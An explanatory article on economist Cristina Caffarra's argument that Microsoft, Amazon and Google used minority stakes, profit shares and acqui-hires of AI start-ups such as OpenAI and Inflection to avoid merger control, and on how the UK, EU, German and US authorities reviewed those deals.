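# Cristina Caffarra on AI partnerships, acqui-hires and gaps in merger control

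## Caffarra's argument and the merger rules it criticises

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra argued in 2024 that the largest technology companies were gaining a hold over artificial intelligence start-ups through deals designed to fall outside merger control. Merger control is the power of a competition authority to review a deal between companies and to block it or attach conditions. The relevant authorities are the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The disputed deals are: Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; Microsoft's hiring of the core team of Inflection, a chatbot start-up; and the stakes that Amazon and Google took in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The large company did not buy the start-up outright in any of these deals.

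### Career and disclosures

Caffarra's background is in economic consulting, a profession that prepares companies' merger cases. She led European competition work at Charles River Associates (CRA) from 2006 to 2022, with a team of over 100 economists, according to ProMarket's author profile, *Cristina Caffarra*. In July 2022 she founded the European practice of another consultancy, Keystone, which she left in 2023. She is an honorary professor at University College London and co-founded the Competition Research Policy Network at the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) in London. She also chairs the EuroStack foundation, a non-profit that promotes European digital technology, according to Global Data Innovation's *Dr. Cristina Caffarra*.

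Her February 2024 article on the AI deals appeared on the website Tech Policy Press. According to the disclosure on her author page there, *Cristina Caffarra*, she had assisted Amazon, Apple and Microsoft "on various matters" over the previous three years, had done work adverse to Google and Facebook, and took no payment for her articles on the site. She had therefore recently worked for two of the three investors whose deals she criticises and against the third. She repeated the criticism in an interview on 19 March 2024, published as The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Antimonopoly and Shifts in the Global Antitrust* (2024). The interviewer, Teddy Downey, noted that his company had sponsored a conference she hosted two months earlier.

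After Caffarra left CRA, teams at the firm worked for the investors whose AI partnerships the CMA was reviewing. One team gave Amazon estimates of supply shares and an economic assessment of its partnership with Anthropic, according to CRA's *CMA clears Amazon’s partnership with Anthropic after phase 1 review*. Another advised Microsoft in the OpenAI inquiry, which ended in March 2025, according to CRA's *CMA closes its merger inquiry into the Microsoft/OpenAI partnership*.

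### What makes a deal reviewable

In the UK, the CMA can review a deal only if it creates a relevant merger situation. Two enterprises must cease to be distinct, meaning they come under common ownership or control, and the deal must pass a size threshold. For completed deals, the CMA has four months from completion, or from the day it learned of the deal or the deal became public, to send the case to an in-depth investigation. Companies generally have no duty to notify, but the CMA can call a deal in on its own initiative.

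The CMA's guidance on jurisdiction, *Mergers* (2025), sets out three levels of control in UK law. The highest is a controlling interest, generally more than half of the votes. The next is de facto control, which means deciding a company's commercial policy in practice without owning a majority of it. The lowest is material influence, the ability to influence that policy without deciding it. An investor with more than 25% of the votes will usually have material influence because it can block special resolutions. The CMA has rarely found material influence in stakes below 15%.

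When the CMA assesses material influence, it considers board seats, loans and supply contracts as well as shares. A start-up that buys nearly all its computing power from one investor could be under that investor's material influence, but only if the investor can use this dependence to steer the start-up's strategy. The CMA does not have to show that an investor has ever used its influence, only that it could. A rise from one level of control to the next can also create a new relevant merger situation, and the outcome of the OpenAI case depended on this rule.

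The size thresholds have changed since Caffarra wrote. In 2024 a deal qualified if the target had UK turnover above £70 million, or if the two parties together supplied at least 25% of some good or service in the UK (the share of supply test). The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised the turnover figure to £100 million and limited the share of supply test to deals in which at least one party has UK turnover above £10 million. It also added a "hybrid" test aimed at large buyers. Under this test, a deal qualifies if one party has a 33% share of supply and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has some link to the UK, even if the two sell nothing similar.

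A young AI company with little UK revenue will often fall below the turnover threshold, so the CMA's power to review a deal involving it will mostly depend on the share of supply test. *Refining the UK competition regime*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, points out that the CMA can choose which goods or services to count and can apply whatever criteria it considers appropriate when it measures the shares. In 2026 the UK government proposed to narrow that discretion.

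EU law sets a higher bar for control. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, the Commission reviews deals that bring a lasting change of control, and control means the possibility of exercising "decisive influence" over a company. In practice, that usually requires the power to block the company's budget, business plan or senior management appointments. The main size threshold is combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with at least two of the companies each having EU turnover above €250 million. Deals can also qualify under a second, lower set of figures, and national authorities can refer some smaller deals to the Commission. Companies must notify the Commission of a qualifying deal and wait for clearance before completing it.

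In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice of large acquisitions of voting shares or assets. The basic threshold in 2024 was $119.5 million. It applies to the value of the deal, not the target's sales, so buying a start-up with no revenue can require a filing. But an investor who buys up to 10% of the voting shares purely as an investment need not file. An interest in a partnership or limited liability company requires a filing only if it gives the investor at least half of the profits, or at least half of the assets if the business closes. Under section 7 of the Clayton Act, the agencies can still challenge any acquisition of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, whether or not anyone filed.

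So a deal can "escape" merger control in different senses. An investment that needs no US filing can still be challenged in the US. The European Commission has no merger powers over an investment that falls short of decisive influence, but the same investment may still amount to material influence under UK rules.

### Buy versus build

Caffarra's economic argument predates ChatGPT. *How Tech Rolls* (Caffarra, Crawford and Valletti, 2020) starts from the observation that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft had made nearly 500 acquisitions since 2010, of which authorities had reviewed only a handful. Public debate at the time was mostly about "killer acquisitions", in which a dominant company buys a young rival to shut it down or tame it. The best evidence came from the drug industry, where Cunningham, Ederer and Ma had conservatively estimated that about 6% of deals ended a competing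 project. Caffarra and her co-authors accepted that such purchases also happen in technology, but doubted that they explained most of the 500.

Their own concern was that an acquisition could end the buyer's plans to build a competing product. A platform that wants to enter a new field can build a product or buy a company that already has one. Managers often compare the two options in internal documents, sometimes with an in-house project already under way. After the purchase, the platform may quietly shelve that project or use the target's assets to develop it, leaving one effort instead of two. They call a purchase a "reverse" killer acquisition when it leads the buyer to drop a rival product it would otherwise have built itself.

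The paper considered the objection that neither product might have succeeded alone, and that it is wasteful for two companies to do the same work. Caffarra and colleagues answered that companies innovate hardest when a rival might overtake them, an insight they credited to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 work. They added that investors already avoid funding start-ups that challenge a dominant platform head-on, so rivalry is scarcer than it appears. Where both products would have reached the market, consumers can gain a lot from real competition. They allowed for exceptions, such as a merger that lets the companies organise their research more efficiently.

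An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a platform has a 60% chance of building a successful scheduling assistant, and a start-up has a 50% chance with its own. One successful product is worth 10 to consumers, and two competing products are worth 25. Without a deal, both succeed 30% of the time and exactly one succeeds 50% of the time, so the expected value is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 10 = 12.5. Now suppose the platform buys the start-up, drops its own project and uses its money and engineers to raise the start-up's chance to 80%. Consumers still have an 80% chance of getting at least one product, but they can no longer get two, so the expected value falls to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

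The answer reverses if the platform's own chance of success, *p*, is low enough. The value without a deal is 5 + 12.5*p*, which is less than 8 whenever *p* is below 24%. Consumers therefore benefit when a platform buys a product it would never have built itself.

Unfortunately *p* is the number that an authority cannot see. Buyers, as the paper concedes, will always insist that they would never have made it alone. Data help little, and internal documents help only "until they are lawyered to death". The paper's own examples bear this out. The CMA had considered the loss of the buyer's own effort in PayPal's purchase of iZettle, Amazon's stake in Deliveroo and Sabre's bid for Farelogix, a supplier of airline software. It cleared the first two after in-depth investigations and blocked the Sabre deal, while a US court rejected the Department of Justice's case against the same deal. (CRA advised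 on all three, as a footnote in the paper discloses; Crawford and Valletti took no part.)

Caffarra and colleagues therefore argued for a rebuttable presumption. An authority would assume that an acquisition by a super-dominant company is harmful, and the company would have to show why it wanted the deal and how consumers would gain. The OECD's *Start-ups, Killer Acquisitions* (2020), a background note for its competition committee, had already called a reversed burden of proof perhaps the most important proposal in the debate. Caffarra and colleagues argued that authorities had spent twenty years avoiding the mistake of blocking good deals and, in technology, had repeatedly allowed harmful ones, so a few wrong prohibitions would be tolerable.

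In *How Merger Control Rolls*, Bishop and Lewis (2021) rejected this on behalf of RBB, a consultancy that, like CRA, represents companies before competition authorities. They found the arguments "weak and unsubstantiated" and wanted authorities to keep judging each merger in detail on its own facts. In *Technology Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne, Bowman and Auer also doubted that the supposed gaps in the merger rules are real.

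Bishop and Lewis have a point about the evidence. The 2020 paper describes reverse killer acquisitions as "empirically more prevalent" than the ordinary kind, but it doesn't count them or name any project that a buyer shelved after a purchase. In the example above, a presumption would also stop a beneficial deal whenever a platform with a low *p* could not prove that it had no serious plans of its own. But case-by-case review requires the authority to prove something that only the buyer's files can show, and that imbalance is at least as strong a reason to shift the burden as how common these purchases are. US agencies have since adopted the theory without the presumption. As *Antitrust Policy and Legal Standards for Build-or-Buy Decisions* explains, under their 2023 merger guidelines they may challenge an acquisition where the buyer could feasibly have entered the market by itself.

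### The workaround claim of 2024

The 2020 paper was about deals that authorities could have reviewed but mostly did not. By 2024 Caffarra was writing about deals that, on her account, companies had designed so that authorities could not review them. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, Caffarra (2024) wrote that the investments of Microsoft, Google and Amazon in AI start-ups "have been deliberately lawyered to remain minority stakes without formal control", and so had required no formal notification. She also returned to the older theory. An investor with an early view of a start-up's research has insurance in case its own models fail, and it might even slow its own effort to catch up.

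In an October 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, Caffarra traced AI partnerships and acqui-hires to tougher merger enforcement against large technology companies. Microsoft needed two years to get its purchase of the games company Activision approved in Europe. The CMA blocked Facebook's purchase of Giphy, and the Commission blocked Booking's purchase of eTraveli. Amazon abandoned its bid for iRobot, and Adobe its bid for Figma. Caffarra argued that ordinary acquisitions had come to look too risky, but the companies still wanted outside talent and technology, so their lawyers structured deals differently to achieve the same result. She calls this "clever lawyering" and lists four devices.

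| Device | How it is supposed to avoid review | Deal that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|
| Time bars | The period for reviewing an early investment has run out, and the investor maintains that later ones leave its control unchanged | Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Apparently passive investment | The investor takes a minority stake and no visible control | Amazon and Anthropic; Google and Anthropic |
| Profit share without equity | The investor has a claim on profits but no shares | Microsoft and OpenAI |
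| Hiring the team | The staff move and the company stays behind as a shell | Microsoft and Inflection |

Caffarra ties only some of these to a particular deal. She attributes the time-bar defence to Microsoft and OpenAI in a footnote, and discusses Inflection as a case of hiring. The Anthropic investments fit the second row because her February article describes them as minority stakes. She names no deal for profit shares, but the description matches Microsoft's position in OpenAI at the time, when it had a claim on profits but no votes.

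Caffarra told The Capitol Forum that merger control is one of the few tools authorities can use before market power has formed. If deals escape it, authorities in Europe have to prove afterwards that a company is dominant and has abused its position. Her February article points to the Google cases, which had gone on for over a decade with little effect. Besides closing the loopholes, she would have authorities use a new theory of harm (their account of how a deal would damage competition) and refuse some investments outright.

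Caffarra infers from the timing and shape of the deals that tougher review caused the change, and cites no internal document or adviser's account. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI fits the timing poorly, because it came in 2019, before any of the five setbacks on her list. AI start-ups also had another reason to take money from cloud companies, since training a large model takes more computing power than most of them could afford. The Inflection deal, in March 2024, fits her chronology much better.

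The devices also exploit different gaps. The exemptions for passive stakes and minority profit shares come from US filing law, while the four-month limit comes from UK law. The other three devices are poorly suited to UK law, because the CMA looks at the substance of an arrangement, can find material influence without any shares, and has confirmed that hiring a team can count as a merger, as the practice guide Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* notes.

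## Microsoft and OpenAI: investment in stages

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. Its largest investment came in January 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Caffarra lists three tranches: $1 billion in 2019, $1 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. The 2021 figure is probably too low. The CMA's decision closing the UK case, *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), omits the 2021 sum but gives a total of $13 billion for the three investments, which leaves about $2 billion for 2021. Microsoft added an undisclosed sum in October 2024.

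Microsoft did not receive ordinary shares for this money. OpenAI was then a "capped-profit" company controlled by a non-profit. Investors' returns had a ceiling, and anything above it went to the non-profit. *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder* (Bass and Nylen, 2023) reported that Microsoft's 2023 investment gave it a right to almost half of OpenAI's financial returns, up to a cap. A share just below half fits Caffarra's suspicion that the deal was carefully lawyered, because it stays under the US filing threshold for profit shares. But the article attributes the unusual structure to OpenAI's own set-up, so it isn't proof that Microsoft designed the deal to avoid review.

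Besides a financial return, the contracts gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology and made it OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. But Microsoft had less formal say over OpenAI after investing $10 billion than after investing $1 billion. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed it to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, which it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right.

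### The boardroom events of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research laboratory. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed the next morning that it would hire any of them, and that evening OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board. In December Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings.

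Caffarra treated control as a question of fact, which authorities can answer only by examining how the start-up actually makes decisions. Microsoft formally had no say in who ran OpenAI, but in November it helped to reverse the board's most important decision within four days (Caffarra wrote "a matter of hours") and gained a place in the boardroom. She thought this should give authorities "rich additional material" for deciding whether Microsoft had control.

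The same events are also evidence against control, since a company that controlled OpenAI would have known that OpenAI's chief executive was about to be fired. Bass and Nylen concluded that the affair showed both Microsoft's influence and its lack of control. They also reported that Microsoft's executives had worried that even an observer seat on the board might attract regulators' attention, but wanted to keep a closer eye on their partner.

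### The time-bar argument

In a footnote to her October 2024 chapter, *Aggressively Weaponizing Scaled Assets to Lock In Absolute Advantage*, Caffarra paraphrased Microsoft's defence as "You already found we had material influence" at the time of the first investment. According to this argument, a later and much larger investment changes nothing about control, so the authority cannot intervene.

The argument under UK law is that if Microsoft acquired material influence through its publicly announced investment of July 2019, the CMA's four-month limit for reviewing it ran out in about November 2019. The 2023 investment was ten times the size of the first, but size does not matter in itself. The CMA could review the 2023 investment only if it raised Microsoft to the next level of control, de facto control.

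The CMA accepted this reasoning. It said it could no longer claim jurisdiction over the original acquisition of material influence because too much time had passed. It also described material influence as a spectrum. This leaves a gap in the law, because an investor can start with slight influence and build it up over several years to a point just short of control without ever creating a second merger.

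The CMA probably could not have done much in 2019 either. Its staff saw no reason to investigate, because the sector was young and OpenAI had no commercial products in the UK. With no UK sales, the investment would probably also have fallen below the size thresholds. By the time OpenAI was important enough to review, the period for reviewing the first investment had long expired.

Caffarra's phrase "already found" needs some qualification. On 1 February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI. The CMA decided not to investigate, on the basis that Microsoft had "likely" held material influence since July 2019 and that the new agreements did not change this. That was an informal view, not a formal finding. The German competition authority made a similar assumption under German law later that year. The first formal UK finding appears to be in the CMA's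 *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision of September 2024 about a different deal. So by October 2024, when Caffarra's chapter appeared, authorities did hold the view that she describes. But the CMA never investigated the 2019 investment at the time, as the law firm Macfarlanes points out in *Open and shut?*

Microsoft told the CMA that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy materially since 2019. OpenAI at first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. Microsoft's admission helped its case, because if it had lacked material influence before November 2023, its part in Altman's return could have given it that influence, and the CMA might have had a new merger to review. The date was therefore crucial, but the CMA explained it in a single sentence, which cited Microsoft's investment, its supply of computing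 power and the close ties between the companies without separating what was already true in 2019 from what developed later.

### Germany and the European Commission

Germany's Bundeskartellamt was the first authority to rule, on 23 September 2023. It published its *Case summary of 15 November 2023* two days before Altman's dismissal, so the ruling could not take the boardroom events into account.

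German law, like UK law, can cover an investment that gives influence without control. In *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, the Bundeskartellamt said it assumed that Microsoft had gained such influence in 2019, or by 2021 at the latest. But the deal-value rule it applied also requires the target to have substantial activities in Germany, and OpenAI had none until 2023. The authority therefore asked whether the link between the companies had deepened recently, and concluded that it had not, even though Microsoft had committed $10 billion in January 2023 under revised contracts. The authority's president, Andreas Mundt, said it would have to look again if Microsoft's influence grew.

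The European Commission announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control over OpenAI. Its review covered the 2023 investment and Altman's return, and the time bar played no part in the decision. EU merger rules require control, so Microsoft's admitted influence was not enough. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called lasting control the key question in a speech reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024).

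Vestager said in the same speech that the Commission was asking further questions under antitrust law, which covers harmful agreements and abuses of dominance. The Commission wanted to know whether exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI could harm competitors. Fortune (2024) reported that the questions were going to Microsoft's rivals. Microsoft welcomed the finding that it did not control OpenAI and said it was ready to answer more questions, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

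That September, Vestager (2024) explained more fully in *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI* that Microsoft's investments did not merit merger review as long as OpenAI stayed independent and could choose other partners. Yet Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, apart from an exception it had allowed for Oracle. The kind of clause the Commission was asking about partly determined how freely OpenAI could choose its partners.

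### The UK inquiry

The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI from 8 December 2023 to 3 January 2024, but did not begin its formal inquiry until 4 March 2025, a day before its decision, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). Caffarra was therefore wrong to write in February 2024 that the CMA had opened "a formal investigation" the previous December. The following month she told The Capitol Forum that formally opening a merger inquiry was a significant step, and praised the CMA for taking it. The mistake is understandable, because the CMA wrote in its decision that it "opened its investigation" on 8 December 2023. But the 15 months of preliminary work fell outside the statutory timetable, and the terms of the partnership changed considerably during that time.

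The CMA asked whether Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control, and examined three possible sources of control.

The CMA first considered funding and governance. Microsoft had few formal rights, but the CMA found that the company had used its position as OpenAI's largest funder to exert considerable influence over commercial policy. The CMA called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. The board had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing him, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors afterwards. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but his colleagues had organised the petition and also put pressure on the board. By October 2024 OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion from a group of investors, which made it less dependent on Microsoft's money.

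The second source was Microsoft's exclusive supply of computing power, which let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, however, Microsoft gave up part of this exclusivity in exchange for a right of first refusal. OpenAI had to offer it new computing contracts first, but could go elsewhere for whatever Microsoft did not supply. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products.

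The third source was Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology. In 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration did not go ahead, but the published decision does not establish whether Microsoft prevented it. OpenAI did reach a deal with Apple, though Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not decide its policy, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA stressed that it had not cleared the partnership of competition concerns.

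The conclusion also applies only to the partnership "in its current form", and the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing power. The decision does not settle the harder question of whether Microsoft had de facto control in late 2023, when OpenAI had fewer alternatives. Macfarlanes suggests that some of the changes may have been a response to the investigation. If so, the CMA's scrutiny loosened the partnership without a ruling, and companies can improve their position by changing their contracts while an authority is still deciding whether it has jurisdiction.

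### Six possible effects without control

In her February 2024 article, Caffarra argued that a partnership could harm competition even if the investor had no formal control. She listed six possible effects, which she said also appeared in a letter that civil-society organisations had sent to the CMA and the Commission that January. The CMA never ruled on these effects, but its decision contains evidence relevant to them.

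| Possible effect | How it would work | Evidence in the CMA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | The investor uses its hold over key inputs to steer the start-up | Microsoft could use the supply of computing power to exert strong influence |
| Competitive advantage | The investor gets early access to new products and features | Microsoft had an exclusive licence and arrangements for adding new technology to its software |
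| Discrimination | Rivals get the start-up's products on worse terms | The CMA feared that rivals might lose access to OpenAI's models, but did not test this |
| Loss of potential competition | The investor stops the start-up from becoming a threat, or slows its own work | OpenAI launched rival products, and Microsoft developed its own models |
| Direction of innovation | Research follows the investor's interests | OpenAI decided which models to develop and what to research |
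| Ecosystem advantage | The investor combines the start-up's technology with assets that rivals lack | Microsoft added AI features to Bing, Windows and its office software |

The main objection is that the two companies remained separate and competed with each other. OpenAI said in December 2023 that it was independent and operated competitively. Microsoft told the CMA that ChatGPT Enterprise, launched in August 2023, directly targeted Microsoft's existing business customers. It also said that OpenAI had decided on its own to connect ChatGPT to Google Drive as well as to Microsoft's OneDrive.

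This is good evidence against the loss of potential competition, but much weaker evidence against the concerns about leverage, early access and discrimination. OpenAI could compete with Microsoft for business customers and still be unable to supply its models through a rival cloud company. The Bundeskartellamt also noted that competition law applies to the cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI because they count as separate companies. The objection may therefore keep the partnership out of merger control, but the exclusivity clauses could still be challenged as an agreement between independent companies.

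Teodora Groza takes a similar view in *AI Partnerships Beyond Control Lessons from the OpenAI-Microsoft Saga*. Groza thinks the CMA was right that there was no merger, and that merger control should not be the main tool for such partnerships. They can give start-ups computing power they could not otherwise get, and the biotechnology industry also grew through dense networks of alliances. Groza sees the danger in exclusive terms and in partnerships that are closed to other start-ups.

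The terms have since become less exclusive. According to Groza, OpenAI began using Oracle's computing capacity in June 2024 under an agreement that included Microsoft. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in US data centres with partners including Oracle. In March it agreed a $12 billion deal with CoreWeave, a cloud company whose largest customer was Microsoft. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% and gave up its right of first refusal over new computing contracts. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and its API stayed exclusive to Microsoft's cloud.

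These changes weaken the case for leverage, because OpenAI can now buy computing power from Microsoft's rivals. They did less to address discrimination, because under the October 2025 terms rival cloud companies still could not offer OpenAI's API to their customers. Caffarra had proposed regular disclosure of all such partnerships, and obligations to deal with rivals on fair terms where a deal proved to be "a merger in all but name". Because this partnership changes so often, regular disclosure would suit it better than a single review.

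The new stake also shows how long the time bar can last. Microsoft can no longer say that it owns no part of OpenAI, and a holding of that size would usually count as material influence in the UK. But the CMA has already found that Microsoft acquired material influence in 2019, so the stake would create a new merger only if it gave Microsoft de facto control.

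## Microsoft and Inflection: hiring the staff instead of buying the company

Inflection was two years old when Microsoft hired most of its staff. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in March 2022, and in May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot designed as a friendly companion. Pi quickly gained over a million users, according to *Rethinking Asset Acquisitions* (Fridman, 2026). Inflection raised more than $1.5 billion from investors including Microsoft, Nvidia and Bill Gates. Investors at one point valued it at $4 billion.

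On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan, along with most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Suleyman became head of its consumer AI division. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, of which $620 million was for a licence to its AI models and around $30 million was for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring. Those figures come from a person familiar with the deal, cited in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Microsoft also increased a line of credit to Inflection and agreed that some of the departing engineers would support their old company for a transition period.

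Inflection kept Pi and turned to building AI models for business customers. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still sell its technology to others. Caffarra describes the $650 million as a payment to hire key personnel, although formally nearly all of it was for the licence. The distinction matters little, because Inflection's investors got their money back with a modest return, much as they would have in a sale.

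### Why the hiring counted as a merger

The CMA could review the deal only if two "enterprises" had ceased to be distinct. In UK law an enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, and doesn't have to be a company. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", not an enterprise. The UK Supreme Court had distinguished between the two in an earlier case. The test is whether the buyer got more than it could have by hiring people and buying equipment separately on the open market.

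Microsoft told the CMA that each employee had decided individually whether to move, and that no offer depended on how many others accepted. It said the licence merely protected its new staff from being sued for using what they knew. Inflection still owned Pi and its technology, and the former employees now worked on Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

The CMA rejected these arguments in its decision of 4 September 2024. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a developer's value lies mainly in the people who keep improving it, and nearly all of those people had moved. Microsoft had obtained the waiver before making the job offers, which made the hiring look like a single transaction. It gained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which carried on Inflection's plans for consumer products inside Microsoft. The CMA said that the team and its know-how would have counted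 as an enterprise even without the licence. Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) calls this the first published decision by any competition authority on an acqui-hire.

The deal also had to meet a size threshold. Inflection had too little UK turnover, so the CMA used the share of supply test and counted UK web visits to 14 chatbots in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of visits, but Pi and Copilot each had no more than 5%. The rest went to ChatGPT, which the CMA attributed to Microsoft because it considered Microsoft to have had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. Including ChatGPT gave the CMA the power to review the Inflection deal, although the same view of Microsoft's influence helped the company in the OpenAI case.

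### Why the CMA found no harm

The CMA then asked whether losing Inflection as an independent competitor created a realistic prospect of a substantial lessening of competition. It examined consumer chatbots and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and other products run on. Its guidelines did not require it to show that Inflection's future products would have succeeded.

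Pi ranked tenth of the 14 consumer chatbots by web visits. Its traffic barely grew between January and April 2024, while many rivals grew substantially. Pi performed about as well as many competitors on standard tests and stood out for its "emotional intelligence", but competing developers told the CMA that this put little pressure on them. The CMA thought that these developers could easily copy Pi's features if consumers came to value them, and that Inflection would have struggled to win customers.

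Inflection's plans to sell foundation models to businesses were at an early stage. None of the potential customers who had looked at its models named a feature that made them more attractive than established suppliers' models. The CMA therefore cleared the deal without an in-depth investigation.

The UK did review this deal. Caffarra complains that when an authority takes on such a case, it "falls at the next hurdle", the theory of harm. She found the Inflection decision "especially sad reading" because the CMA accepted that hiring a team could amount to buying a company, but then looked for harm in the conventional way.

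Her criticism is only partly fair. She objects that a snapshot of market shares will never produce high enough numbers, but the combined share here was high, though Pi contributed little to it. The CMA also considered Inflection's product plans, internal documents from both companies and evidence from rivals and customers. The strength of that evidence is hard to judge because the published decision omits most of the internal documents' contents.

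### The European Commission's attempt to take the case

The European Commission also concluded that the deal was a merger, reasoning that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in chatbots and foundation models. Microsoft had told the Commission about the deal under the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to report planned mergers involving digital services, but disputed that the deal was a merger, according to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?*

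But the deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, so the Commission turned to Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets member states ask it to examine a deal that affects trade between them and threatens competition on their territory. The Commission invited referrals in the summer of 2024, and seven countries responded.

The Dutch authority, the ACM, was one of them. In *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*, it worried that Microsoft had eliminated an innovative new entrant, and described Pi as a success whose user base had grown substantially in a short time. That seems to conflict with the CMA's finding, though both could be true if Pi grew fast in 2023 and stalled in early 2024.

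On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Illumina/GRAIL, a case about a gene-sequencing company's purchase of a cancer-test developer. It held that a member state cannot refer a deal to the European Commission if it has no power to review the deal under its own merger law. All seven countries withdrew their requests for a review of the Microsoft/Inflection deal, and the European Commission (2024) announced on 18 September that it would take no decision on it.

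The EU case ended before anyone had tested the effects on competition. The EU thresholds depend on turnover, and an outright purchase of Inflection would also have fallen below them, so the case did not end because Microsoft hired the team instead of buying the company. That choice mattered more in the US, where buying the company for $650 million would have required a filing, while hiring its staff and taking a non-exclusive licence generally does not.

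In November 2024 Germany's Bundeskartellamt also concluded that it could not review the deal, but for a different reason. It said that acqui-hires can transfer a start-up's competitive potential to the buyer, and that its deal-value threshold allows it to review them. The price was high enough in this case, but Inflection lacked the substantial activities in Germany that the threshold also requires, because Pi had too few users there.

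### "Weaponization of scaled complements"

Caffarra objects more broadly that current market shares cannot measure future power. A start-up with few users and almost no revenue will nearly always have a small share, whether it is about to fail or become a serious rival. She thinks this is why authorities cleared Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In her view, what matters is who controls the inputs that everyone will need.

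Both the CMA and Microsoft accepted part of this. The CMA acknowledged that market shares had "material limitations" where companies constantly launch new products, and Microsoft told it that shares were a poor guide to the future. Haekens (2026), in *Reverse Acquihires in AI*, argues that the European Commission nevertheless seems to presume that a deal is harmless if it adds less than five percentage points to the buyer's share. Haekens sees this in the Commission's approvals of Microsoft's purchases of Skype and Activision and Google's purchase of Fitbit. Such a presumption would clear almost any acquisition of a young company. But uninformative shares can't show that a deal is harmful either, so an authority needs other evidence.

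Caffarra proposes a new theory of harm in her chapter for the AI Now Institute, which she calls the "weaponization of scaled complements". Complements are assets that are worth more together than apart, such as computing power and a team that knows how to train models. She worries that a few companies own some of these assets on a scale nobody else can match, and use them to move into new fields before anyone can challenge them. She borrows the idea of weaponised assets from the economist Cecilia Rikap.

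She doesn't turn this into a legal test, but it implies roughly what an authority would have to show: that the buyer controls chips, computing power or data at exceptional scale, and that the deal combines those assets with a start-up's staff or technology in a way that lets the buyer occupy a new field first. The authority would not have to find a high share of a defined market, or model exactly how power in one market passes into another. The harms would be other companies losing the chance to develop the field differently, customers paying more later, and the largest companies deciding the direction of innovation.

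Under this approach, an authority would look at Microsoft's cloud business, its licence to OpenAI's technology and the products through which it can distribute a chatbot, such as Windows. Pi's tenth place would hardly matter. The CMA's data allow a rough check of this theory. Microsoft had used those assets to support Copilot for about a year, yet Copilot had no more than 5% of UK chatbot visits, which suggests that scale does not guarantee success in a new field. But the data leave out mobile apps and the use of Copilot inside other Microsoft software, where Microsoft's advantage was probably greatest.

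The theory has no clear limit, which is a serious difficulty. Nearly every AI project at a large cloud company combines computing power and data with machine learning, including projects it develops entirely in-house. Caffarra objects to companies doing this "aggressively", but doesn't explain how to distinguish aggressive from ordinary competition. In *Startup Acquisitions, Error Costs, and Antitrust Policy*, Kevin Bryan and Erik Hovenkamp favour more intervention when dominant companies buy start-ups, and propose the buyer's market power and the value of the deal as signals of risk. A payment of $650 million to a company with very little revenue would stand out. But these signals would only help an authority choose which deals to examine, and it would still need a way to decide which to prohibit.

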